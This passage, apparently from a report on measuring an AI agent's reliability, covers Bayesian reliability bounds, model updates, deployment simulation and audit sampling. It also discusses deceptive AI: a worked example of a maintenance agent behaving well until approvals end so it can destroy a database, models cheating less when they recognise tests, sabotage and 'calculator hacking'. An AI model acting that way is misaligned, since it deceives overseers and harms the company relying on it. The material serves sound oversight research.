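A reduction of 82% in injury crashes over 270 million miles is very unlikely to be due to chance. American drivers suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 208 over 270 million miles. A fleet with 82% fewer would have about 37, and chance would typically shift that count by only about six either way. Waymo counts crashes rather than injured people and uses its own comparison group, so these numbers only show the scale. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the comparison is fair, for example whether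 the human drivers used the same kinds of road and reported their minor injuries as consistently. If it is fair, the result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers under the conditions they drove in.

A driving record is weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries, because deaths are about 70 times rarer. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three fatal events in 270 million miles. A fleet just as dangerous would have none about 5% of the time, and a fleet 82% safer would still have at least one about 41% of the time, so one fatal crash more or less could easily mislead. Showing that the cars are no worse than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Showing a fatality rate 82% below the human one would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

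Deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries, because fatal crashes may have different causes from the minor collisions that make up most of an injury count. A system could be very good at avoiding minor collisions without being equally good at avoiding fatal crashes. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for cars that mostly drive in cities. Similarly, the maintenance agent's record of ordinary bad changes is evidence about disasters only if the company has some reason to think that the two have the same causes, and a mistyped setting may have little in common with the deletion of a database and its backups.

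Zhao and colleagues warn more sharply about another substitute measure, how often per mile a human driver has to take over from a test car. A falling rate does not imply a safer car, and treating it as if it did could be dangerous. As a system improves, its supervisors may become less alert and less able to step in when they should. A developer judged by the rate also has a reason to lower it rather than improve safety. If the maintenance agent's engineers reject fewer changes each month, the agent may be getting better, or the engineers may be reading less carefully.

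### Starting from beliefs one can defend

A deployer usually knows something about an agent before its record begins, such as how the developer tested it or what independent safeguards surround it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record, but it normally needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. When the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on details of the prior that the analyst chose for mathematical convenience.

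Conservative Bayesian inference lets the deployer state only the beliefs it can defend instead of a complete prior. For instance, the deployer might be 80% confident that the agent's failure rate is no higher than one in a million. Infinitely many complete priors agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after taking the record into account. If the stated beliefs and the statistical model are right, the deployer's confidence should be at least that high, whatever its full beliefs are.

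With a clean record, it is possible to work out this least favourable prior by hand. Let *b* be the failure rate that the deployer wants to rule out, *ε* a much lower rate that the developer aimed for, and *θ* the deployer's confidence, before seeing the record, that the agent meets the developer's target. If the agent does meet it, the least helpful possibility is that its rate is exactly *ε*, since any better agent would be more likely to produce a clean record. If the agent misses the target, the worst case is a rate just above *b*, because such an agent fails the requirement but is as likely as possible to look clean. The prior therefore puts probability *θ* on the first rate and 1 − *θ* on the second. After *n* clean actions, the odds that the agent meets the requirement are

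*θ* / (1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *ε*) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ

and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to fatal crashes, supposing that a company aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The company needs 69 million miles without a fatality if it is 90% confident from the start that it has met its target, and 476 million if it is only 10% confident. RAND's figure is 275 million. The table uses the same formula for the maintenance agent, with a target 100 times better than the requirement in each case.

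| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets its target | Clean record needed for 1 in 10,000 | Clean record needed for 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 weeks | 145 years |
| 80% | 16 weeks | 303 years |
| 50% | 30 weeks | 572 years |
| 10% | 52 weeks | 999 years |
| Rule of three, for comparison | 30 weeks | 577 years |

Good prior evidence can shorten the company's wait by several months when the concern is ordinary failures. It also shortens the wait when the concern is disasters, but not enough to make it practical. Under the formula, no amount of clean operation supports a claim stricter than the target *ε*, because the deployer has not stated any belief about agents that do better than *ε*.

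The prior confidence also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last *n* products all met their reliability target. If we start from ignorance, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90%. But this assumes somebody has shown that all eight met the target. If the target is one disaster in a billion changes, nobody could have shown that by watching the products work, just as nobody can for the new one.

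A result that is conservative for one question can be too optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that a system will handle its next *m* tasks without failure. The least favourable prior for that forecast differs from the one for an upper bound on the failure rate. A deployer that wants to know about the coming year should therefore calculate the worst case for that year.

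### When one success makes the next more likely

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. The maintenance agent might easily violate this assumption by installing the same update on 50 similar machines with the same script. If the changes in each batch of 50 succeed or fail together, 30,000 changes amount to only 600 independent trials, and the 95% bound is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

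In that example, the company knows about the batches and can correct for them. More often, a deployer thinks its trials are probably independent but cannot be sure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this kind of doubt. Its model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure will follow another. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes.

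Salako and Zhao consider hypothetical assessors of a nuclear plant's protection system who want to show that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The assessors think it 5% likely that successive tests are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests, their worst-case confidence at first rises much as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens in their model whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero.

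A long enough run of successes could reduce confidence in a system. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 would have the same 99.99% chance of passing a billion tests as of passing a thousand. If the tests are independent, a good system that fails once in a million tests on average will probably have failed at least once after several million. A spotless record of that length is therefore much more likely if something is wrong with the tests than if the system is good and the tests are independent. The tests may all have been easy, or the program that marks them may be unable to recognise a failure.

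In a simple example, the company is 80% confident that its maintenance agent fails at most once in a million changes, and it wants to be 95% confident that the agent fails at most once in 10,000. If the company is certain that the changes are independent, 16 weeks without a failure are enough. If it instead assigns a 5% probability to perfect correlation, then in the worst case its confidence rises from 80% to just under 94% after about 57 weeks and then declines, never reaching 95%. The decline is slow, with confidence still above 85% after 19 years. The ceiling is therefore a more pressing problem for a real deployer than the decline, because the company would reach it in the second year and gain nothing from waiting longer.

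These figures are lower limits on the company's confidence, and the confidence it should have may be higher. They assume the worst case, in which every good agent fails at a rate of exactly one in a million changes. If the company had grounds for thinking that the rate might be far lower, the decline would begin much later.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies two exceptions. The first is a system simple enough that it might contain no faults. Such a system could produce an endless clean record, so confidence does not fall. Confidence still levels off, at about 94% with the numbers above, because worthless tests would also produce an endless clean record. Nobody could assume that an agent built on a large neural network might be free of faults.

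The second exception is a record with a few failures. A failure followed by successes proves that the tests are not perfectly correlated and that the checks can detect at least some failures. A long enough run of successes after that can bring confidence close to certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more. This only works if the assessor's initial doubts about independence are weak enough compared with their confidence in the system. If those doubts are too strong, worst-case confidence stays at zero however long the testing continues.

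A deployer therefore learns more by testing the unwelcome explanations for a spotless record than by extending the record. It can run known bad changes through its checks to see whether the checks catch them, and compare the difficulty of the agent's past tasks with that of future ones. Neither step would expose a strategic agent, which deliberately produces correlated successes as long as it expects to be watched.

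### Records that leave out what went wrong

Even an accurate count of failures may omit important detail, such as the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some operational records distinguish these two errors, while others contain only the total.

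The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor's first error, but after that it can matter enormously. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. An assessor who knows only that a mistake occurred needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the worst case. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion. If the second assessor also cannot rule out that a sound monitor would never make that kind of mistake, no number of later correct decisions is enough to restore that confidence.

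The better-informed assessor needs more evidence because knowing the type of error allows a more damaging explanation. A good monitor might make one error in ten billion decisions, and nearly all its errors might be needless interventions. If the one recorded error is a missed danger, it is much more surprising from a good monitor than an unspecified error would be, so it counts more heavily against the monitor. The first assessor also calculated a worst case, but only for the evidence in the record, and the result was far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the total and keeping the lowest result.

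For the maintenance agent, "one failed change" could mean an update that somebody had to rerun or a deleted table that somebody restored just in time. The company should record which it was while people still remember.

Salako and Muhammad assume that somebody has judged each outcome correctly. They do not model unnoticed failures, which need the separate correction for sensitivity. They acknowledge that judging outcomes can be hard. When a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the car may or may not have been in danger, and investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The maintenance agent's record from the approval period has the same gap. Whenever an engineer rejected a change, nobody found out whether it would have done harm. Some of the 29 rejected changes may have been harmless, and one might have caused a disaster.

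## Why good behaviour so far may not continue

Suppose the company's accurate records show that the maintenance agent made at most one bad change in 10,000 last year. That figure describes one version of the agent, doing last year's work, while engineers read every change. It may no longer hold if the developer replaces the underlying model, if the company assigns different work, or if engineers stop checking and the agent had behaved well only because they were.

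### When the developer changes the agent

Driverless cars raise this problem whenever their software changes. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how far a new version must drive, given the old version's record. They use the company from the earlier conservative Bayesian calculation as their example. That company was 90% confident from the start that its cars met their target, so it needed 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. It updates the software after the first version has driven those miles.

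If the company is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old record counts in full and the new version needs no more miles. If the company is 99% confident, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed.

The large jump comes from the shape of the worst case. Let *θ* be the company's initial confidence that the old version meets its target failure rate *ε*, and *φ* its confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior then contains three possibilities. Both versions just meet the target, with probability *θ* + *φ* − 1. Or both have a failure rate just above the required limit *b*, with probability 1 − *θ*. Or the old version was practically flawless and the new one has a rate just above *b*, with probability 1 −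 *φ*. After *n* clean trials of the old version and *m* of the new one, the odds that the new version meets the requirement are very nearly

(*θ* + *φ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / [(1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *b*)ᵐ]

The last term does not contain *n*, so the old version's failure-free record, however long, is no evidence against the possibility that the old version was excellent and its successor is bad.

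Zhao and colleagues argue that the company cannot assume 69 million miles would be enough to assess the new version from scratch. That figure depended on strong direct evidence that the tested version met its target. For the new version, the company has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

The same formula gives waiting times for the maintenance agent. The figures here assume a requirement of 1 in 10,000, a target of one in a million, 90% initial confidence in the old version and eight clean weeks on its record. If the company is 99% confident that an update is no worse, it needs about two more clean weeks. At 90% it needs 13 weeks, and at 80%, 19. A longer record for the old version would hardly help, since at 80% no record could bring the wait below 17 weeks. An extremely long record would even lengthen the wait, because it fits a flawless old version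 better than one that just met its target. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

Developers may not leave a version in place for 19 weeks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares four models in the GPT-5 series released about ten weeks apart on average. Its data also suggest that 80% confidence in an update would often be too high. Across three changes of model and nine kinds of disallowed content, the newer model produced more in 14 of the 27 comparisons. Hateful content, for example, went from 11 responses per 100,000 to 38, then 18, then 39.

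Some of the 14 increases were tiny, and disallowed content in a chatbot differs from bad changes to a database. But a company that knew only that its agent had a new model might reasonably put *φ* nearer 50%. It would then need 33 clean weeks, more than the 30 that the rule of three requires for an agent with no history. Closely related models can also differ in more serious conduct. In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to show the same behaviour.

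### When the work changes

An agent can become less reliable, even if it stays the same, when its work changes. Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to a car that moves from one city to another, with *φ* as the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous than the old ones. A change of season can also matter if a company tests a car in summer and wants to know how reliable it will be the following winter.

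A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of tasks. Suppose 95% of the maintenance agent's changes are routine updates, which go wrong once in 100,000 times, and 5% are database migrations, which go wrong once in 1,000. Overall, the agent makes one bad change in about 17,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If this record leads the company to raise the share of migrations to half, the failure rate rises to about 1 in 2,000, even though the agent is as good at each task as before.

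Separate counts for each kind of task would expose this, but each count grows more slowly than the total. At 50 migrations a week, it would take at least 60 weeks to show that no more than 1 in 1,000 fails. People may also have kept the riskiest jobs for themselves while the agent was on trial, in which case the record contains no evidence about those jobs.

Longer tasks cause a similar problem. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining the task, independently of the others, a 20-step task fails about 0.2% of the time and a 2,000-step task about 18%. A real agent might do better by noticing and correcting its slips, or worse if an early false assumption spoils everything that follows. A deployer can't tell which from a record of short tasks.

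Conditions drift even without a deliberate change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during the period. The largest shifts, however, tended to come with a new model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

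A deployer would like to know how a new version will behave before relying on it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for predicting this, called deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, choose a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Language-model graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and a separate audit searches for new kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

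Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about a tool's results. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in 7. In three of its six misses, the test found no extremist content from any of the models, so it could not predict a rise or a fall. Across all 27 comparisons, including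 the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. The simulation's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had changed little, so the forecast of no change was already accurate for those. Eleven kinds had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation had the smaller error for eight of them. This is somewhat reassuring for a deployer, who has more reason to worry about the behaviours that change.

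The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the behaviour became three times as common. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, but they have not yet demonstrated this in a new forecast.

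The timing of the forecasts also affects how strongly they count as evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new ones in April, before any of them had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. The simulation still scored better than the difficult prompts, but they no longer present that result as a confirmed prediction.

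Tests on a sample of conversations will miss most rare behaviour. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the lowest rate the study could expect to detect was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. There is little evidence for that assumption. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. OpenAI puts the lower limit for measuring behaviour in general at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

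Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things. A company can't give an untested agent access to its real databases to find out whether it deletes them. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, in a test with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave that model the original record of each task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model that tried to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Guessing would give 50%.

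The company could use the same approach when its agent gets a new model, by replaying last year's 52,000 changes on simulated systems. If none went wrong, this could show that the new version makes at most one bad change in about 17,000. That would be enough for the ordinary requirement and much quicker than waiting 19 weeks. The result would depend on the simulation being faithful, the graders being reliable, and next year's work resembling last year's. Even then, the replay would provide very little evidence about the risk of disasters.

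An outside auditor usually has no access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 WildChat conversations for each new model, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use them to spot large differences between models, but not to certify a low failure rate. The study tested public data only for chat, so public data may work less well for agents.

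### When good behaviour is an investment

Everything so far assumes that the agent's conduct does not depend on who is watching. Economists have studied what happens when it does. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person when they can see that person's actions but not their motives. The other person may be a friend, who shares the first person's interests, or an enemy. An enemy can benefit from acting like a friend for a time, by giving accurate information or doing useful work, because this builds a reputation they can exploit later. Betrayal becomes worthwhile once the enemy would gain more from it than from keeping their reputation. The temptation is therefore greatest when the stakes are high or the relationship is about to end.

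The same reasoning explains why people can often work together for years without a binding contract. Even a selfish partner behaves well while future dealings are worth more than cheating today. An agent with bad aims might therefore do excellent work for a long time, and the company would benefit from it. But the company could not conclude from that record that the agent would still behave well when more was at stake.

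Suppose the maintenance agent wanted to destroy the customer database. The engineers stopped 29 of last year's 30 bad changes, so an attempt now would have perhaps a 3% chance of getting past them. Suppose also that the chance would be 90% without approvals, and that a failed attempt would get the agent shut down. Even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the approvals would ever end, waiting would give the agent a 9% chance of success, three times its chance now. Behaving well in the meantime would also make the approvals more likely to end.

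If a strategic agent behaves perfectly under observation, a clean record is as likely from it as from a sound agent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent is strategic. By Bayes' rule, that probability stays at 5% however many clean changes the company observes.

The result is very different if the strategic agent sometimes slips. Suppose it gives itself away once in every 1,000 actions on average, while a sound agent never acts that way. The strategic agent then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of producing 1,000 clean actions. After such a run, the odds that the agent is strategic fall from 1:19 to about 0.37:19, which is a suspicion of about 1.9%. The table shows the effect of other slip rates.

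| How often a strategic agent gives itself away | Suspicion after one clean week | Suspicion after one clean year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 5% |
| Once in 1,000,000 actions | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Once in 100,000 actions | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Once in 10,000 actions | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| Once in 1,000 actions | 1.9% | Practically zero |

Only detected slips count. If the company's checks catch 10% of slips, an agent that slips once in 1,000 actions belongs in the row for once in 10,000.

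One reply to this argument is that perfect consistency is very hard to maintain. The agent would have to pursue an aim that conflicts with its work across thousands of separate tasks, and during many of them it may have no memory of the others. Each time, it would have to judge correctly whether anyone was watching or might search the logs months later, and keep its plan out of its written reasoning. People who lead double lives often make mistakes, and a particular AI agent may be much worse at this than a person.

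Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a position of this kind about the company's own models, claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Inferring from one version to the next has the weakness that Zhao and colleagues identify, and the report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. An agent that misbehaves only in one rare situation doesn't need much skill at hiding its misalignment, because it behaves well the rest of the time.

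The reply is a good reason to lower the suspicion, but how far depends on how likely flawless deception is, which the record cannot show. Suppose the company divides its 5% into 4% for a strategic agent that slips once in 1,000 actions and 1% for one that never slips. A clean year removes practically all of the 4% and leaves the 1% untouched. A company that considers flawless deception nearly impossible can end up with almost no suspicion, while one that considers it likely stays about as suspicious as before. The two could have identical records and still disagree, and they would need evidence about what the agent is able to do to settle the matter.

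### Whether an agent can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. A strategic agent can save its good behaviour for tests only if it can tell them from real use, and evaluators can measure this ability.

Many tests are very easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of the records from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated conversations as tests, so it could barely tell the two apart.

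The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that someone might be testing its alignment. This happened in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Broader reasoning about oversight, which they call "metagaming", appeared in 62% of the scheming runs and 76% of runs in another set that gave the model chances to cheat, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the cues that the model is being tested, which may be its greatest advantage over conventional tests. But it still gives an agent few chances to do something really harmful, because such chances are rare in ordinary conversations.

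Newer models appear to be more alert to being tested or monitored. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure includes runs in which the model didn't then act differently, and the rate may be much lower in ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

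A model that notices every test could still behave the same way as when it isn't being tested. Cheema calls this "evaluation invariance" and regards it as the proper goal, since people could then rely on test results however good models became at noticing tests. Anthropic also asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

To measure invariance, a tester changes what the model believes about its situation and checks whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with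 it. Peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers only one task with an unusually blunt hint. If the pattern is real, though, a tester whose test Fable 5.2 could recognise would underestimate its cheating rate on that task by a factor of about five, and would greatly overestimate its improvement over Fable 5.1.

After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test, both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Better scores in the same kind of test could not settle this, because both explanations predict them.

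Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on bad results than on good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed everything was simulated. If the maintenance agent deletes a database because it wrongly believes it is in a test, the company still loses $50 million.

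## What checking a sample of the agent's work can reveal

A sampling audit is much cheaper than checking everything the agent does. The company could pay an engineer $250 to closely examine 50 randomly chosen changes from the week's 1,000, instead of $5,000 to examine them all.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 changes are bad. Each has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all ten stay out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40%. If the checker notices only 70% of the bad changes they examine, each bad change has a 3.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 30%. If only one of the 1,000 changes is bad, this checker has a 3.5% chance of catching it, and a checker who notices every bad change they examine has a 5% chance.

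*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on factory inspection, points out that a batch may contain bad items even when the sample contains none. If a perfect checker finds nothing wrong with 50 of the agent's 1,000 changes, the company can be 95% confident only that no more than 56 of the 1,000 were bad.

An audit has more chances to catch failures that keep happening. If the agent makes ten bad changes every week, the chance that the 70% checker catches at least one rises to 76% after four weeks and 94% after eight. The same is true of a fault that stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them. A given deficiency has a 32% chance of detection in one audit and about 69% over three. The figure for three audits assumes that each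 has an independent chance of finding the deficiency, but an auditor who doesn't understand backups may miss the same broken backup every year.

Sampling is useful for frequent failures that the company can repair, but not for single disasters. If an agent deletes the customer database, the data may be gone before anyone checks the change. Even ordinary failures may be too rare for a small sample. The maintenance agent proposed 30 bad changes last year, and a weekly audit of 50 changes would have found about one of them. To establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of bad changes from sampled changes alone, a perfect checker would need 30,000 clean checks, which would take more than 11 years at 50 a week. But an audit can find failures, such as broken backups, that would not appear in the operating record.

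### Checking the riskiest changes more often

The company can improve the audit without adding checks. If 20 of the week's changes affect databases or backups, the engineer can check all 20 and pick the other 30 at random from the remaining 980. The chance of catching a bad change among the 20 then rises from 3.5% to 70%, while the chance of catching any other bad change falls to about 2.1%. To prevent a disaster, the engineer has to check the 20 before they take effect.

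Financial auditors have long done something similar. They sample accounts in proportion to the largest possible error in each, which they take to be the account's reported value. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes this practice and how election auditors can apply it to batches of ballots. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor estimating what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. To be completely certain, the auditor would have to work down from the largest transaction until the rest were too small to matter. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error can sample at random, favouring large transactions, and stop much earlier. An AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong can reduce the work further. If the guesses are useless,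 the method stops relying on them, and its statistical guarantee still holds.

The company must correct for the weighting when it estimates the total number of failures. Each of the 30 ordinary changes in the sample represents about 33 others like it, so one bad change among them suggests about 33 bad changes that week, though an estimate from a single finding is very rough. The company can make this correction only because it knows each change's chance of selection. If an engineer picks whatever looks suspicious, the company can't use the results to estimate the agent's average performance, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

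Changes are also harder to rank by risk than transactions. An account's reported value limits how much money can be missing from it, but a minor edit to a settings file might switch off every backup. The company therefore needs to keep checking some of the changes that look harmless.

### When to stop checking

An auditor can often save work by deciding in stages. Under one plan in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the auditor examines 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than three are bad. Under another, the auditor first examines 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is bad and rejects it if at least four are. If two or three are bad, the auditor examines another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than four bad items. Both plans accept a batch with 5% bad items about 8% of the time, but for a batch with 1% bad items, the second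 needs only about 106 checks on average instead of 134.

The statistician Abraham Wald took this idea further in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), with a test that allows a decision after every check. The company first chooses a failure rate that it would accept, say 0.1%, and one that it would not, say 1%. It also chooses how often it is willing to make each kind of mistake, here 5%. It then keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how strongly the results favour 0.1% over 1%. Each clean check multiplies the ratio by

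0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009

and each bad change multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. The company accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. If every check is clean, the number needed is

ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 325.4

so the company can accept after 326 clean checks. This takes about seven weeks at 50 a week and costs $1,630. If one check finds a bad change, the company needs 580 clean ones to accept. If it finds two in the first 185 checks, it rejects the agent.

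Wald's test needs roughly 400 checks on average if the agent's true rate of bad work is 0.1%. A test with the same error limits but a fixed number of checks needs about 628, and accepts the agent if no more than two find bad work. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test that is at least as accurate needs fewer checks on average when the true rate is one of the two rates the test compares. If the true rate is between those two, Wald's test can take longer and may either accept or reject the agent.

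If checks catch only 70% of failures, the company needs 466 clean checks rather than 326. An agent that passes may still be too unreliable to work without approvals. At a failure rate of 0.1%, ordinary bad changes would cost an average of $50 for every change the agent makes, ten times the cost of an approval. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,270 clean checks, or 65 weeks at 50 a week.

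Unlike an ordinary test, Wald's test allows the company to look at the results after every check. Suppose the company uses an ordinary test to rule out a failure rate of 1%, with a 5% chance of wrongly doing so. It could plan on 299 checks and allow no failures, or allow one failure in 473 checks, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. Each of these tests has an error rate of about 5% if the company chooses it in advance. But if the company looks at the results at each of these five points and stops as soon as the agent passes, an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing.

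With an ordinary statistical test, checking the results more often produces more false positives. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied the experiments that companies use to compare two versions of a web page. It reports that repeated checks can more than double the false positive rate within 10,000 observations, and that the rate reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated an analyst who checked after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, when there was no real effect. The ordinary test produced false positives far more than 5% of the time, while a test designed for repeated checks stayed below 5%.

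Zhou and colleagues explain such tests in terms of betting. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails 1% of the time, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, whenever the bettor decides to stop. The running ratio in Wald's test behaves like this bettor's wealth. The strict guarantee requires a ratio of 20 rather than 19, which takes 332 clean checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that a test that can be stopped at any time is less powerful at a given sample size than the best test planned for that size. A company that fixes its sample size in advance can rule out a 1% failure rate with 299 clean checks.

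Zhou and colleagues also use this method for audits that deliberately search for an agent's weak areas, which finds systematic faults better than random sampling does. The auditor can choose each test based on earlier results, and sometimes reaches a rigorous conclusion after only 20 tests. A failed audit proves that the agent has a weak area, subject to the test's error rate. A pass shows that it has none only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one, so the company needs to know how good its auditors are.

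### Measuring the auditor with planted faults

The most direct way to measure an auditor's sensitivity is to plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. The company could add 20 harmful changes to the work its engineers review, without telling them which changes were planted, and make sure none takes effect. If the engineers catch 14, their estimated sensitivity is 70%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If they caught 70 out of 100, it would run from about 60% to 79%. The company should use a value near the bottom of the interval when it corrects its failure counts.

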